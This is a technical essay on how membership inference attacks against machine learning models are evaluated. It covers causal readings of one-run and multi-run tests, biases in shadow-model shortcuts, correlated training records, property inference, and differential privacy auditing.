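One-run evaluation corresponds to a randomised trial with interference, like a vaccine trial. Fair coins still decide which records are included, so there is no confounding. But adding one record changes the model on which the evaluator scores every other record. People in a vaccine trial mostly affect those they meet, whereas any record can affect any other, by an amount nobody can observe.

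Interference complicates the definition, because a record has a potential score for each way the n coins could land instead of just two. Even and colleagues define the effect by changing only the record's own coin, leaving the others as they fell, and averaging over all the randomness. The resulting advantage depends on n. A model trained on D plus 5,000 test records may memorise any one of them more or less than a model trained on D plus that record alone, so one-run and multi-run evaluations can give different answers and both be correct. How reliable one-run estimates are depends on the stability of the training algorithm, meaning how little one record changes the model.

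Zero-run evaluation is an observational study with interference, comparable to estimating a vaccine's effect from hospital records. The interference arises because the members were trained on together, as in the one-run procedure. There is also confounding, because a record's features affect both its chance of being a member and its score. For example, an article's date determines whether it could have been in the training data, and may also affect how well the model predicts the text.

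Suppose that, among the six invented records, the three easy ones are the known members and the three hard ones are the known non-members. The evaluator sees an average score of 0.94 for the members and 0.20 for the non-members, and reports an advantage of 0.74. The true average effect is 0.30 for all six records and only 0.10 for the three members. Overlap also fails, because the non-members include no easy record to show how such a record scores when left out.

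In the zero-run procedure, Even and colleagues take the members' population as the target because they want to learn how much the model memorised the kind of data it trained on. The evaluator therefore needs a comparable non-member for every kind of member, but not the reverse. If these non-members exist, the evaluator can try to correct the estimate by giving them more weight.

### Why the multi-run average is right, and what it costs

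In the multi-run procedure, the ordinary measures and the causal ones are equal. For the advantage, the argument takes two steps:

E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y(1) | A = 1] = E[Y(1)].

A member's observed score is its Y(1), which gives the first equality. The coin flip doesn't depend on the record, so the included records have the same distribution of Y(1) as the target population, which gives the second. By the same argument, the average score of non-members is E[Y(0)]. Subtracting this from the members' average gives the causal advantage. Replacing the score with 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise gives the TPR and FPR. The AUC follows because it is computed from those two rates.

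The evaluator can therefore estimate the causal advantage by subtracting the non-members' average score from the members' average score. Even and colleagues bound the error for scores between 0 and 1. If n₁ records turn out to be members and n₀ non-members, then with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−t),

error ≤ √(2t/n₁) + √(2t/n₀).

The number t sets the confidence level. For 95% confidence, 4e^(−t) must equal 0.05, so t is about 4.38. If half of the n models are for members, the bound simplifies to 4√(t/n). Keeping the error to at most 0.1 then requires about 7,000 trained models.

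This figure is pessimistic because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of scores and is looser than necessary. The paper's appendix gives a bound half as wide for the TPR, and Hoeffding's inequality, the standard one behind such results, gives that narrower width for any score between 0 and 1. A conventional 95% interval, which treats the averages as normally distributed, is narrower still. The last column of the table uses that interval and assumes the scores are as spread out as possible.

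| Error allowed | Models needed, bound above | Models needed, narrower bound | Models needed, conventional interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7,000 | 1,800 | 380 |
| 0.05 | 28,000 | 7,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 700,000 | 175,000 | 38,000 |

An evaluator should therefore expect to train at least several hundred models to distinguish an advantage of 0.1 from zero, unless the scores vary much less than they could. Halving the error takes four times as many models in every column. Measuring the TPR at a low FPR is harder, because it needs a thousand or more non-members and here each one requires a separate training run.

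Even and colleagues ran the procedure on linear regression, which takes little compute to train. They trained each algorithm 400 times, including an extra record in half of the runs, and repeated the experiment on 100 independent samples. The loss attack had an average AUC of 0.56 against a model with more parameters (2,500) than training records (2,000), and 0.50 against one trained with differential privacy at an ε of about 0.6.

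For neural networks, most evaluators reuse the same models to score many records. Carlini and colleagues scored all 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 with the same 256 shadow models, half of them trained on any given image. At six minutes a model, training 256 models takes about 26 hours, whereas training 7,000 would take 29 days. Even and colleagues class this work as multi-run, but each model is trained on 25,000 of the test records, so it is more like the one-run procedure repeated 256 times with new coin flips. The error bound above can't be applied as if the 12.8 million scores were independent, because scores from the same model are all affected by that model's peculiarities.

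The shortcut also leaves only 128 non-member scores per image, far too few to measure an FPR of 0.1% for that image. Evaluators therefore pool the scores of all images and all models and apply a single threshold. At an FPR of 0.001%, the whole pool contains 64 false alarms, compared with an average of a quarter of one per model. That is still few, and Jebreel and Sánchez found that with 256 models the threshold varied much more between runs at an FPR of 0.001% than at 0.1%.

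### Two problems with the standard shortcut

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, found that the shortcut itself distorts the results in two ways.

The first problem comes from reusing one dataset. In the ideal version of LiRA, each shadow model trains on a fresh sample from the population. In practice, the evaluator draws each model's N training records from a fixed pool of N₊ records. The training sets overlap, so the models are too similar and a record's score varies too little between them. In the extreme case where N equals N₊, every model trains on the same data, and a record's score varies only because training is random.

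According to a classical result on sampling, the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − N/N₊. With the usual choice of half the pool, it falls by half. This inflates the AUC. If a record's scores as a member and as a non-member both follow bell curves, as LiRA assumes, the AUC for that record is

Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ_in and σ²_in are the mean and variance of the record's scores as a member, and μ_out and σ²_out are the same for its scores as a non-member. Halving both variances multiplies the number inside Φ by 1.41. A true AUC of 0.70 would come out as 0.77. If each model trained on 90% of the pool, it would come out as 0.95.

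The simplest correction is to divide the measured variances by 1 − N/N₊ and stretch the test scores to match. It needs no extra training, but it can overcorrect, because some of the variance comes from random starting parameters and the order of the training batches, and a fixed pool doesn't reduce that part. Jälkö and colleagues therefore also propose a correction that separates this part from the rest by training models at two values of N/N₊ and measuring how the variance changes.

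They tested both corrections on 100 target records from each of two datasets, with training sets of 1,000 records. As a reference, they estimated each record's AUC from models whose other training records came from the whole population dataset. Without a correction, the average AUC was too high, and the excess grew with the share of the pool used. Both corrections brought it close to the reference on PatchCamelyon, which contains tissue images. On Adult, which contains census records, the simple correction tended to underestimate the AUC when models used a large share of the pool, and the more elaborate one did better. The image models were pretrained networks with only a final layer retrained. A network trained from scratch probably varies more from run to run because of its random initialisation, which would make the inflation smaller than the formula implies.

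Whether this is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The estimate is too high if the evaluator wants to know how exposed a record would be among fresh draws from the population. But an attacker who knows that the training set came from a particular pool is less uncertain about the model, so the smaller variance is appropriate for that attacker. The multi-run procedure of Even and colleagues deliberately holds D fixed, and its guarantee applies only to that D. The error is to measure exposure within one pool and report it as a general property of the training algorithm.

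The second problem is that a pooled threshold can give records very different FPRs. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the FPR of the pooled scores is the average of the records' individual FPRs. Suppose a threshold gives half the records an FPR of 0.1% and the other half 1.9%. The evaluator reports 1%, but a non-member in the second half is wrongly flagged 19 times as often as one in the first. The causal FPR has the same limitation because it is also an average over the target population.

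The remedy is to put every record's scores on the same scale before pooling them. For each record, the evaluator subtracts the mean non-member score and divides by the standard deviation of the non-member scores, reversing the sign if members tend to score lower. If each record's non-member scores are normally distributed, they then have the same distribution for every record, so any threshold gives every record the same FPR. The offline version of LiRA already does this.

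To check the remedy, the researchers trained 4,096 models, enough to measure each record's TPR separately at an FPR of 1%, and averaged these TPRs. Pooling the raw LiRA scores overstated this average in every setting they tried. Pooling the rescaled scores came close to it with as few as 64 models. The pool correction lowered the estimates further, whether or not the scores had been rescaled.

As in the earlier example, averages can hide rare outliers in real cases. Jälkö and colleagues cite work by Aerni and colleagues in which the average TPR was 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, but some individual records reached 99.9%. Finding those records from their individual TPRs takes a very large number of models. Computing each record's AUC from its fitted bell curves takes less computation, but an AUC can miss a leak that happens only rarely.

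## When training records depend on one another

The membership game draws every training record independently from one population. Humphries and colleagues object that developers rarely get their data this way. A hospital trains a model on its own patients, a school on its own pupils, and a health authority on hospital stays in its own region. Patients of one hospital live near one another, see the same doctors and fill in the same forms, so their records depend on one another. This dependence comes from the data, whereas interference arises when an evaluator scores many records on one shared model.

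Most evaluations miss the effect because researchers split one dataset at random into members and non-members, so both halves contain the same mix of hospitals. Humphries and colleagues argue that such tests underestimate the danger to a real hospital's patients, and that the usual differential privacy bound doesn't cover these patients.

### A game with several populations

Their alternative, the mixture game, starts from K populations, such as the patients of the K hospitals in a city.

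1. The challenger picks one population at random and draws n records from it independently. They form the training set S.
2. The challenger trains a model θ on S.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin b.
4. If b = 0, the challenger picks a record z at random from S. If b = 1, the challenger picks one of the other populations at random and draws z from it.
5. The adversary receives z, θ, the training algorithm, n and a description of all K populations, and guesses b. The adversary does not learn which population supplied S.

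Once the hospital is fixed, its records are independent. But the adversary doesn't know the hospital, so each record gives information about the others. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly people, a six-year-old in the training set suggests that most of the other patients are children too. If all K populations are identical, the game is the same as that of Yeom and colleagues.

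The record alone still gives no clue about membership. A member comes from a hospital that the challenger chose at random and a non-member comes from a different one, but each is equally likely to come from any of the K hospitals. Each record value z therefore has the same probability whichever way the coin lands, and an adversary without the model can only guess. If the model reveals which hospital it was trained on, the adversary can do better by checking whether z resembles that hospital's patient records.

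### Why the privacy bound fails

With independent records and δ = 0, differential privacy limits the advantage to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). To see where the argument breaks, Humphries and colleagues compare how likely the adversary is to see a particular z and θ when z is a member and when it is not. Let W stand for the other n − 1 training records. If z is a member, the probability is

P(z) · Σ_W P(W | z) · Pr[T(W + z) = θ],

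where T is the training algorithm. If z is a non-member, some other record z′ fills the last place in the training set, and the probability is

P(z) · Σ_z′ P(z′) · Σ_W P(W | z′) · Pr[T(W + z′) = θ].

If neither probability can exceed L times the other, the advantage is at most (L − 1)/(L + 1).

When records are independent, P(W | z) and P(W | z′) both equal P(W), so each possible W has the same weight in both expressions. The training sets W + z and W + z′ differ in one record, so differential privacy limits the ratio of their output probabilities to e^ε for every W. L is therefore at most e^ε, which gives the usual bound.

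When records depend on one another, the weights differ. A set W full of children is likely if the last record is a child and unlikely if it is an elderly patient, so the sums no longer match term by term. In the extreme case, each hospital's population consists of copies of a single record. A member z then implies a training set of n copies of z, and a non-member implies n copies of something else. The two sets differ in all n records, so the definition of differential privacy has to be applied n times, and the only limit on L is e^(nε). (The expression for non-members treats z as unrelated to the training set, which isn't quite true in the mixture game because z must come from another hospital. This changes the weights, but the limit is the same.)

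For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, e^(nε) is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. This makes the bound on the advantage effectively 1, compared with 0.005 for independent records at the same ε.

A good attack exists in this case, although a useless bound doesn't prove that by itself. Suppose every patient of one hospital smokes and no patient of the other does. The developer publishes the number of smokers among the 10,000 training records plus random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε = 100, which is a standard way to achieve ε = 0.01. The true count is either 0 or 10,000, and the chance that the noise pushes it across the midpoint is about 1 in 10^22. The adversary therefore learns which hospital the records came from, and can tell from z whether the patient belongs there.

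Dependence in real data is usually weaker. If only m training records, including the tested one, depend on one another, as the records of a family might, the same reasoning shows that L is at most e^(mε).

| Related records (m) | Highest advantage at ε = 0.01 | Highest advantage at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.964 |
| 100 | 0.462 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 1.000 |

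A small ε thus protects a family of four quite well, but it can't hide a feature that a whole hospital shares. Differential privacy still limits the effect of a single record, so Humphries and colleagues don't consider it flawed. They argue that when records depend on one another, this limit no longer implies a limit on membership inference.

### The experiments

To test whether ordinary attacks benefit from dependence between training records, Humphries and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, both with differential privacy at various values of ε and without it. They ran the average-loss attack of Yeom and colleagues, a version of it with the best possible threshold and, where enough data remained, the attack of Shokri and colleagues with five shadow models. None of these attacks uses information about the dependence. As a control, they pooled the members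 and non-members of each test, split the pool at random and trained again.

The experiments used six datasets. Adult holds 1994 US census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS holds records of criminal defendants, used to predict reoffending. The other four are datasets on heart disease, Portuguese pupils and hospital stays in Texas, and a separate extract from the US census.

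| Data | Members | Non-members | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, split into two clusters | 10,000 from one cluster | 10,000 from the other | Close to 1 from ε = 1 upwards |
| COMPAS, split into two clusters | 2,000 from one cluster | 2,000 from the other | Almost 1 at ε = 10 |
| Heart disease | All 123 to 303 patients in one of four databases | All patients in the other three | Clearly above the control |
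| Pupils | 423 from one school | 226 from another | Above the control |
| Texas | 10,000 stays in health region 3 | 10,000 stays in other regions | Modestly above the control |
| Census | 10,000 from the separate extract | 10,000 from Adult | Well above the control, for every attack |

For the cluster tests, Humphries and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar records within each category the network had to predict. The network might then be trained on one sort of high earner, while the high earners among the non-members were of quite another sort. It was much less accurate on the non-members, so their losses distinguished them from members. They present this as an extreme case that may not occur in practice.

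A second set of tests on Adult made the training set unrepresentative in a single respect. The researchers varied the share of men in the training set from 0% to 100%, kept the non-members at half men and half women, and deleted the sex column. Training only on women at ε = 0.01 gave about the same advantage as training on a balanced set with no privacy protection. When at least 75% of the training records were men, the advantage could turn negative, meaning the attack flagged non-members more often than members. The network predicted women's incomes more accurately than men's, even when trained only on men, so the attack wrongly flagged many non-member women. A similar test with education gave the same pattern, and the incomes of less educated people were easier to predict.

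The researchers also tested the networks on 2,500 held-out records with the same share of men as the training set. The networks predicted these about as accurately as the training records, so a developer who holds only the unrepresentative data would conclude that the model generalises well and leaks little.

### Fixed populations

In the game, the challenger picks the training population at random, but in most of the experiments the same population always supplies the members. This difference affects how to read these numbers.

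Suppose a model learns nothing specific to the hospital that supplied its data, but hospital A's cases are easier than hospital B's. At a given threshold, the loss attack flags 80% of A's patients and 50% of B's as members, whichever hospital's data trained the model. The advantage is therefore 0.3 if A supplied the members and −0.3 if B did. The mixture game picks each hospital half of the time, so the two average to zero, but an experiment that always trains on A would measure an advantage of 0.3 even though nothing has leaked. The negative advantages on Adult show that differences in difficulty affect the results.

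Differences in difficulty between the groups don't explain the cluster results, because Humphries and colleagues got very similar results when they swapped the clusters. Such differences probably don't fully explain the heart-disease results either. Each of the four databases took a turn as the training set, and the one with the hardest cases should have had a low advantage if difficulty were the only cause. But the researchers report the school, Texas and census tests in one direction only, so part of the gain there may come from one group being easier. The control can't rule this out, because shuffling removes the differences in difficulty together with the dependence.

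In the heart-disease control, the attack's advantage slightly exceeded the bound for independent records, which should have held there. Humphries and colleagues attribute this to the small pool, from which they drew distinct records, while the theorem assumes that records can repeat. This explanation is doubtful, because the proof needs only that a training set with a given patient can be paired with one that lacks that patient and differs in one record, and a random split still allows this. A likelier cause is the attack, which uses the best threshold for the records in the test. With 303 members, 617 non-members and no leak, the best threshold would show an advantage of about 0.04 by chance, while the bound at ε = 0.01 is 0.005.

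### Splitting the advantage in two

Salem and colleagues reply to the criticism by proving that winning the mixture game combines two separate achievements, only one of which is membership inference in the usual sense.

The idea is to bring in a group of people whom the mixture game never tests, namely patients of the training hospital who are not in the training set. Call them neighbours, and call the patients of other hospitals outsiders. Suppose an attack flags 95% of members, 92% of neighbours and 10% of outsiders. Its advantage in the mixture game is the difference between members and outsiders, 0.85. This splits into

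(0.95 − 0.92) + (0.92 − 0.10) = 0.03 + 0.82.

The 0.03 gap between members and neighbours is the attack's advantage in the game of Yeom and colleagues, played with patients from one hospital. The 0.82 gap between neighbours and outsiders involves nobody in the training set, so it shows only that the model reveals which hospital's patients it was trained on.

Salem and colleagues identify this larger gap with property inference, which means learning a fact about the population that the training data came from. In a property-inference game, the challenger trains on one of two populations and the adversary guesses which. The gap compares two kinds of record on one model, while property inference compares two models. The two comparisons can be linked because the hospitals are chosen at random, so a round in which the model comes from A and the outsider from B is just as likely as the reverse.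 Rounds can therefore be regrouped so that the record always comes from A and only the model changes. An adversary who wants to know whether A supplied the training data can draw a record from A, give it to the mixture attack with the model, and answer "A" if the attack outputs "member".

For K populations, the result is

Adv(mixture) = average of Adv(MI_i) + average of Adv(PI_ij).

Here MI_i is the ordinary membership game inside population i, and PI_ij is the property-inference game between populations i and j. The MI average is over all populations, and the PI average is over all ordered pairs of different populations. The theorem replaces each average with a maximum, which gives an upper bound on the mixture advantage.

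Differential privacy still limits the membership part of the advantage, because the records inside one population are independent. At ε = 1, that part can be at most 0.462. The advantage in the Adult cluster tests was already close to 1 at ε = 1, and swapping the clusters made little difference, so more than half of it must have come from property inference. The check on Adult with 2,500 fresh records supports this, since a loss attack can hardly tell members from neighbours when the model is equally accurate on both.

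The regrouping fails if the populations are fixed. The gap between neighbours and outsiders then also includes any difference in how easy the two groups are to predict, and Salem and colleagues' theorem does not cover that gap. The theorem fits the game that Humphries and colleagues wrote down better than it fits the school, Texas and census experiments.

### What property inference can reveal

Researchers studied property inference before it came into this debate. Suri and Evans's *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) formally defines such attacks, partly to separate them from the statistical learning that a model is supposed to do. *Distribution inference risks*, by Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), gives the example of an online shop that studies a competitor's recommendation system to find out the competitor's best-selling products.

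Hartmann and colleagues extend the game from two populations to any number, so that the adversary can estimate a quantity such as the share of women among a shop's customers. The adversary's advantage is its improvement over the best guess without the model. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, that guess is 0.5, which is off by 0.25 on average. An attack that is off by 0.05 on average would have an advantage of 0.20.

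Differential privacy gives little protection here. Salem and colleagues prove this with an algorithm that publishes a noisy count. For example, suppose 50% of patients smoke at one hospital and 60% at another, and one of the hospitals publishes the number of smokers among its 10,000 training records, with the same Laplace noise as before, at ε = 0.01. The expected count is 5,000 for the first hospital and 6,000 for the second. The random choice of patients gives the count a standard deviation of about 50, and the noise has one of about 141. An adversary who guesses the hospital by whether the published count is above or below 5,500 is wrong less than 1% of the time. More training data makes the guess more accurate, because the gap between the expected counts grows while the Laplace noise stays the same.

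This example also shows that the theorem's maximum can be far too high. The adversary almost always knows which hospital supplied the data, so the property-inference advantage is about 0.99. But in the mixture game the adversary must also decide whether z belongs to that hospital, and whether one person smokes is only weak evidence of that, so the advantage is at most about 0.1. It comes close to the maximum only when a record contains enough detail, such as postcodes or local treatment codes, to show where it came from.

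Salem and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can resist one of the two attacks without resisting the other. An algorithm that publishes the exact number of smokers in a large training set reveals the hospital's smoking rate but almost nothing about whether any one smoker was in the set. Conversely, suppose that each record carries a label for its hospital, that the hospitals are otherwise identical, and that the algorithm publishes all of its training records without the labels. This exposes every member but doesn't reveal which hospital the records came from.

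Evidence from real models agrees with the theory. Salem and colleagues cite Ateniese and colleagues, who found that a differentially private classifier of network traffic still revealed whether its training data included traffic from Google, and Suri and colleagues, who found that property inference remained a high risk for neural networks trained with differential privacy.

A developer may be able to reduce this leak by changing what the model learns. Hartmann and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation, a training method that favours relationships that hold across several sources of data. A model trained in the ordinary way on photographs of cows in fields and camels in deserts may learn to rely on the background. Invariant risk minimisation is meant to make it rely on the animal, which looks the same everywhere. Similarly, a model that uses only what is true of every hospital can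 reveal less about any one of them. In some cases, the method offered protection without making predictions worse, but it needs data from several sources, and a single hospital may have only its own.

### Is resembling the patients a breach of membership?

Suppose an adversary concludes that a cancer clinic supplied a model's training data and that a woman's record looks like the clinic's records, and so guesses that hers was in the data. Humphries and colleagues would count a correct guess as successful membership inference. On Salem and colleagues' analysis, the guess may not depend on whether her record was in the data.

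The case for calling it a breach of her membership is that an employer who decides she has cancer can do her the same harm however the evidence is classified. Hartmann and colleagues describe an adversary who wants to know whether someone is in a database of cancer patients, where each patient contributes several days of weight and blood-pressure readings. The adversary doesn't know the exact readings but can estimate their usual range from the person's appearance and fitness. In the game that Hartmann and colleagues call distributional membership inference, the challenger trains either with or without one person's data, and the adversary, who knows only what those data tend to look like, guesses which. If nobody else has the same distribution, finding it in the training data amounts to finding the person. Salem and colleagues include a very similar game in their survey and class it as distribution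 inference, though they acknowledge that its purpose is to learn whether a person took part.

One objection is that the clinic's model exposes neighbours almost as much as members. If the attack flags 95% of members and 92% of neighbours as members, leaving a patient out of the training set would barely have protected her. Shokri and colleagues aimed to measure only the extra exposure that comes from being in the training data, which is small here.

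The right answer seems to depend on what share of the clinic's patients are in the training set. Suppose the adversary can recognise the clinic's patients perfectly but can't tell which of them are in the training set. If 90% are, a flagged patient is a member with probability 90%, and it hardly matters to her whether the attack detects membership or only that she attended the clinic. If 5% are, that probability falls to 5%. The mixture game gives an advantage of 1 in both cases, because it never tests the adversary on clinic patients outside the training set. Humphries and colleagues are right that a random split can hide a serious exposure, but a high score in their game doesn't show that the attack can pick out who was in the training data.

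The model's contribution to the harm also depends on whether the clinic's involvement is secret. If the developer announces it, the adversary can compare the woman's record with those of the clinic's typical patients without querying the model. Any harm from that comparison comes from the announcement and from how distinctive her record is. The model adds only what it reveals about members beyond what it reveals about their neighbours.

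### An older argument about differential privacy

Researchers had a similar dispute about databases before it arose in machine learning. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) traces much of it to a 2011 paper in which Kifer and Machanavajjhala denied that differential privacy works without assumptions about the data. They wanted a guarantee that hides the evidence that a person took part, and argued that deleting one record does this only when records are independent. In one of their examples, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, who become friends there. Removing Bob's account and his links leaves the friendship between Alice and Charlie, which is evidence that he took part.

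Li and colleagues wrote in 2013 that "differential privacy's main assumption is independence", and Liu and colleagues made a similar claim in 2016. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, disputed Liu and colleagues' statements at length. The inventors could cite a 2006 paper in which Cynthia Dwork accepts that a harmful disclosure can still happen but promises a participant that "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".

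Tschantz and colleagues explain the disagreement with the example of Ada and her son Byron, who are considering a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Ada's condition affects Byron's, so the published result carries two records' worth of information about her. There are two ways to state what differential privacy might promise her. Let Xᵢ be her record and θ the published output. The associative reading compares the output among cases where her record happens to have one value or another:

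Pr[θ | Xᵢ = x] ≤ e^ε · Pr[θ | Xᵢ = x′].

The causal reading compares the output after someone sets her record to one value or the other and leaves everything else alone:

Pr[θ | do(Xᵢ = x)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[θ | do(Xᵢ = x′)].

The notation do(…) comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Tschantz and colleagues prove that differential privacy implies the causal inequality however the records are related. It implies the associative inequality only with an extra assumption, such as independent records or an adversary who already knows all the other records. Observing that Ada's record is positive makes Byron's more likely to be positive, but changing what Ada writes on her form does not change Byron's record.

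As an extreme case, suppose Ada and Byron always share the same condition, an observer gives them a 50% chance of having the disease, and the survey uses ε = 1. If only Byron takes part, the result can raise the observer's estimate for Ada to at most 73%. If both take part, it can rise to 88%. An observer can therefore learn more about Ada than e^ε seems to allow, and can learn a good deal even if she stays out. The guarantee still holds for Ada's own choice to take part, since adding her record multiplies the odds by at most a further e^ε.

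Tschantz and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows none of the records may learn more from a release than the "strong adversary", who knows all but one. In the mixture game, a strong adversary would already know from the other n − 1 records which hospital they came from, and at a small ε would learn almost nothing more from the model. An adversary who doesn't know the hospital learns it from the model. A bound for the strong adversary therefore carries over to the game of Yeom and colleagues but not to the mixture game.

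Some later definitions of privacy also count an adversary's ignorance of the data as protection. In the thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines found that two of these definitions have undesirable consequences when records are correlated, and proposed a causal version to address the most direct problems.

Both readings are useful. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the causal reading helps a person decide whether to take part, while the associative reading matters to the participants as a group. They mention a study that trained a network to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Even if the study had used differential privacy, anyone could apply the network to a photograph of somebody who never took part. One person's refusal to join would barely change the network, so a person worried about it would have to persuade others to refuse too.

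A developer could choose a stronger guarantee that rules out all such inferences only by giving up most of the data's usefulness. Machanavajjhala (2012) summarises the "no free lunch" theorem in lecture slides. Under this theorem, no method can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the adversary knows. In the noisy count example, to hide all 10,000 patients of a hospital together at a total ε of 1, the developer would have to set ε to 0.0001 for each record. The noise would then have a scale of 10,000, equal to the number of patients, which would make the count useless.

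### What a richer game can settle

The mixture experiment is itself a randomised game, so it isn't evidence against games in general. Salem and colleagues think no single game suits every purpose and recommend building one to match the threat. A game can easily include dependence between hospitals, and including it made it possible to separate the two kinds of leak. Humphries and colleagues' criticism applies to a narrower practice, in which a researcher reports a result from a random split, or a bound proved for independent records, as the risk to patients at a particular hospital.

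Even so, an advantage in the mixture game depends on which populations the evaluator lists as much as on the model. The artificial clusters in Adult gave an advantage close to 1, while Texas health region 3 gave a modest increase over the control. The game also treats the K listed populations as equally likely. A real adversary may already have a good idea of which hospital supplied the data, in which case the game overstates what the model reveals.

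The game also assumes that records within each population are independent. As before, this assumption can fail when a hospital treats several members of one family or when one patient accounts for several stays. The membership part of the advantage then has a weaker bound, like those in the table for groups of related records. An evaluator can treat all of one patient's stays as a single unit, but families are harder to identify. Attacks that flag near-copies of training records raise a related problem.

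The missing neighbours are easier to add. An evaluator can keep some of the training hospital's own patients out of training, then report how often the attack flags members, neighbours and outsiders. This requires no extra models and shows how much of the attack's advantage depends on a person's own record. If each hospital also takes a turn as the training population, differences in difficulty cancel out on average. The main drawback is that less data is left for training. The Cleveland heart-disease database has 303 patients, so keeping a third of them as neighbours would leave about 200 to train on.

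## Many test records in one training run: interference

Steinke and colleagues proved that an auditor can check a differential privacy guarantee with a single training run. Earlier researchers had attacked many records on the same model to save computation, but had no proof that the results were valid, because guesses about records that share a model are not independent.

### Guessing many coins at once

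The auditor starts with m records, often canaries, which are made for the test and meant to be easy to detect. As in any one-run evaluation, a fair coin flip determines whether each record is "in" or "out" of the training data, and the auditor scores them all on one model. The auditor then guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and may abstain on the rest. A large share of correct guesses is evidence that the algorithm is less private than its developers claim.

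The difficulty is that the m coins together can change m training records. Treating those records as a group would give the factor e^(mε) from the hospital example, which is useless for large m. Steinke and colleagues take the coins one at a time instead. Suppose the auditor sees the trained model and also learns the coins of records 1 to i − 1. The coin of record i started at even odds. Its two results correspond to training sets that differ in one record, so the model the auditor sees is at most e^ε times likelier under one result than under the other. By Bayes' rule, the auditor's guess about record i is right with probability at most

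e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

This limit holds whatever the earlier coins were. The number of correct guesses out of r therefore behaves, at best, like the number of heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability. (A nonzero δ adds a small correction.)

At ε = 1 the limit is 73.1%, so an auditor making 1,000 guesses could expect to get at most 731 right, and the chance of getting 770 or more right is below 5%. An auditor who gets 770 right can therefore reject a claim of ε = 1 with 95% confidence. Without an allowance for luck, the 77% success rate would correspond to an ε of 1.21.

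Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, using 5,000 canaries among 50,000 training records. The auditor saw the model after every training step and could insert artificial gradients (a gradient is the change to the parameters computed from a record). For guarantees of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

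The proof holds even when other records affect a record's score. Interference can make the audit underestimate the privacy loss but not overestimate it. It can, however, make a one-run estimate of the causal membership advantage too high or too low.

### Two records on one model

Suppose test records A and B are two photographs of the same unusual boat, and the score is the probability the model gives to the correct label. These are invented scores for the four ways the coins can land.

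| Coins | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither in | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Only A in | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Only B in | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Both in | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If A is not in the training set, adding B raises A's score from 0.30 to 0.60. Adding A raises its own score by 0.50 if B is out, but by only 0.30 if B is in, because the model has already learned from B most of what it would learn from A.

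This interference cannot happen in a multi-run evaluation, because A and B have separate models. A's score is always 0.30 or 0.80, regardless of B's coin flip.

Averaged over B's coin flip, A's gain from its own inclusion is 0.40. B's gain is 0.60 if A is out and 0.40 if A is in, an average of 0.50. The causal advantage in a one-run evaluation of these two records is therefore 0.45, while the multi-run advantage is 0.55. Both numbers are correct, because the two procedures measure the exposure of the same photographs when the other records in the training set differ.

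Random inclusion still identifies the one-run advantage, meaning that an evaluator who repeated the whole procedure many times and pooled the scores would recover it. This works because each record's coin is independent of the others', so members and non-members have the same mix of companions on average. In the table, members' scores average 0.85 and non-members' 0.40, a difference of 0.45. Even and colleagues prove identification for the advantage and for the causal versions of the TPR, FPR and AUC.

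A one-run evaluation trains only once, so it gives only one row of the table. If only A is in, the estimate is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. If only B is in, it is 0.20. If the coins agree, the run doesn't have both a member and a non-member to compare. Both usable estimates are too low because the other photograph is always in the training set for the non-member and never for the member. In a run with 500 members, each member has 499 other members in the training set and each non-member has 500, so this particular error nearly vanishes.

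### Whether the estimate settles

Averaging over more records makes an estimate more accurate when the scores are independent, but this is not guaranteed when the scores all depend on the same model. For example, a training algorithm might memorise every record perfectly in half of its runs and nothing in the other half. If a memorised record scores 1 and any other record scores 0, the causal advantage is 0.5. A one-run evaluation would give 1 or 0, however many test records it used. A multi-run evaluation would approach 0.5 as the number of runs grew.

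A theorem by Even and colleagues gives conditions under which the one-run estimate converges, including two versions of algorithmic stability, a concept from learning theory.

- A training algorithm is α-error stable if replacing one training record changes the model's expected loss on a fresh record from the target population by at most α.
- It is β-uniform training stable if replacing one training record changes the loss on any of the other training records by at most β.

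For the plain loss attack, with scores between 0 and 1 and n test records, the theorem bounds the gap between the estimated and the true causal advantage. With probability at least 1 − Ce^(−t), where C is a constant, the gap is of order

√(t/n) + √(n·t·α²) + √(n·t·β²).

The √(t/n) term is ordinary sampling error, which multi-run evaluation also has. The other two terms come from interference and grow with n.

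The α term comes from the non-members. The model hasn't trained on them, so their average score is close to the model's expected score on fresh records. That expected score depends on which test records went into training. About n/2 did, and each can change it by at most α. Because the records and coins are random and independent, these changes mostly cancel, and their total is of order √n·α rather than the n·α/2 possible if they all went in the same direction. The β term arises in the same way from the members, whose losses shift a little when another training record changes.

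This table leaves out the constants and sets t to 1. The β term follows the same arithmetic as the α term.

| Test records (n) | α | Sampling error, 1/√n | Interference error, √n·α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1/50,000 | 0.032 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 1/50,000 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
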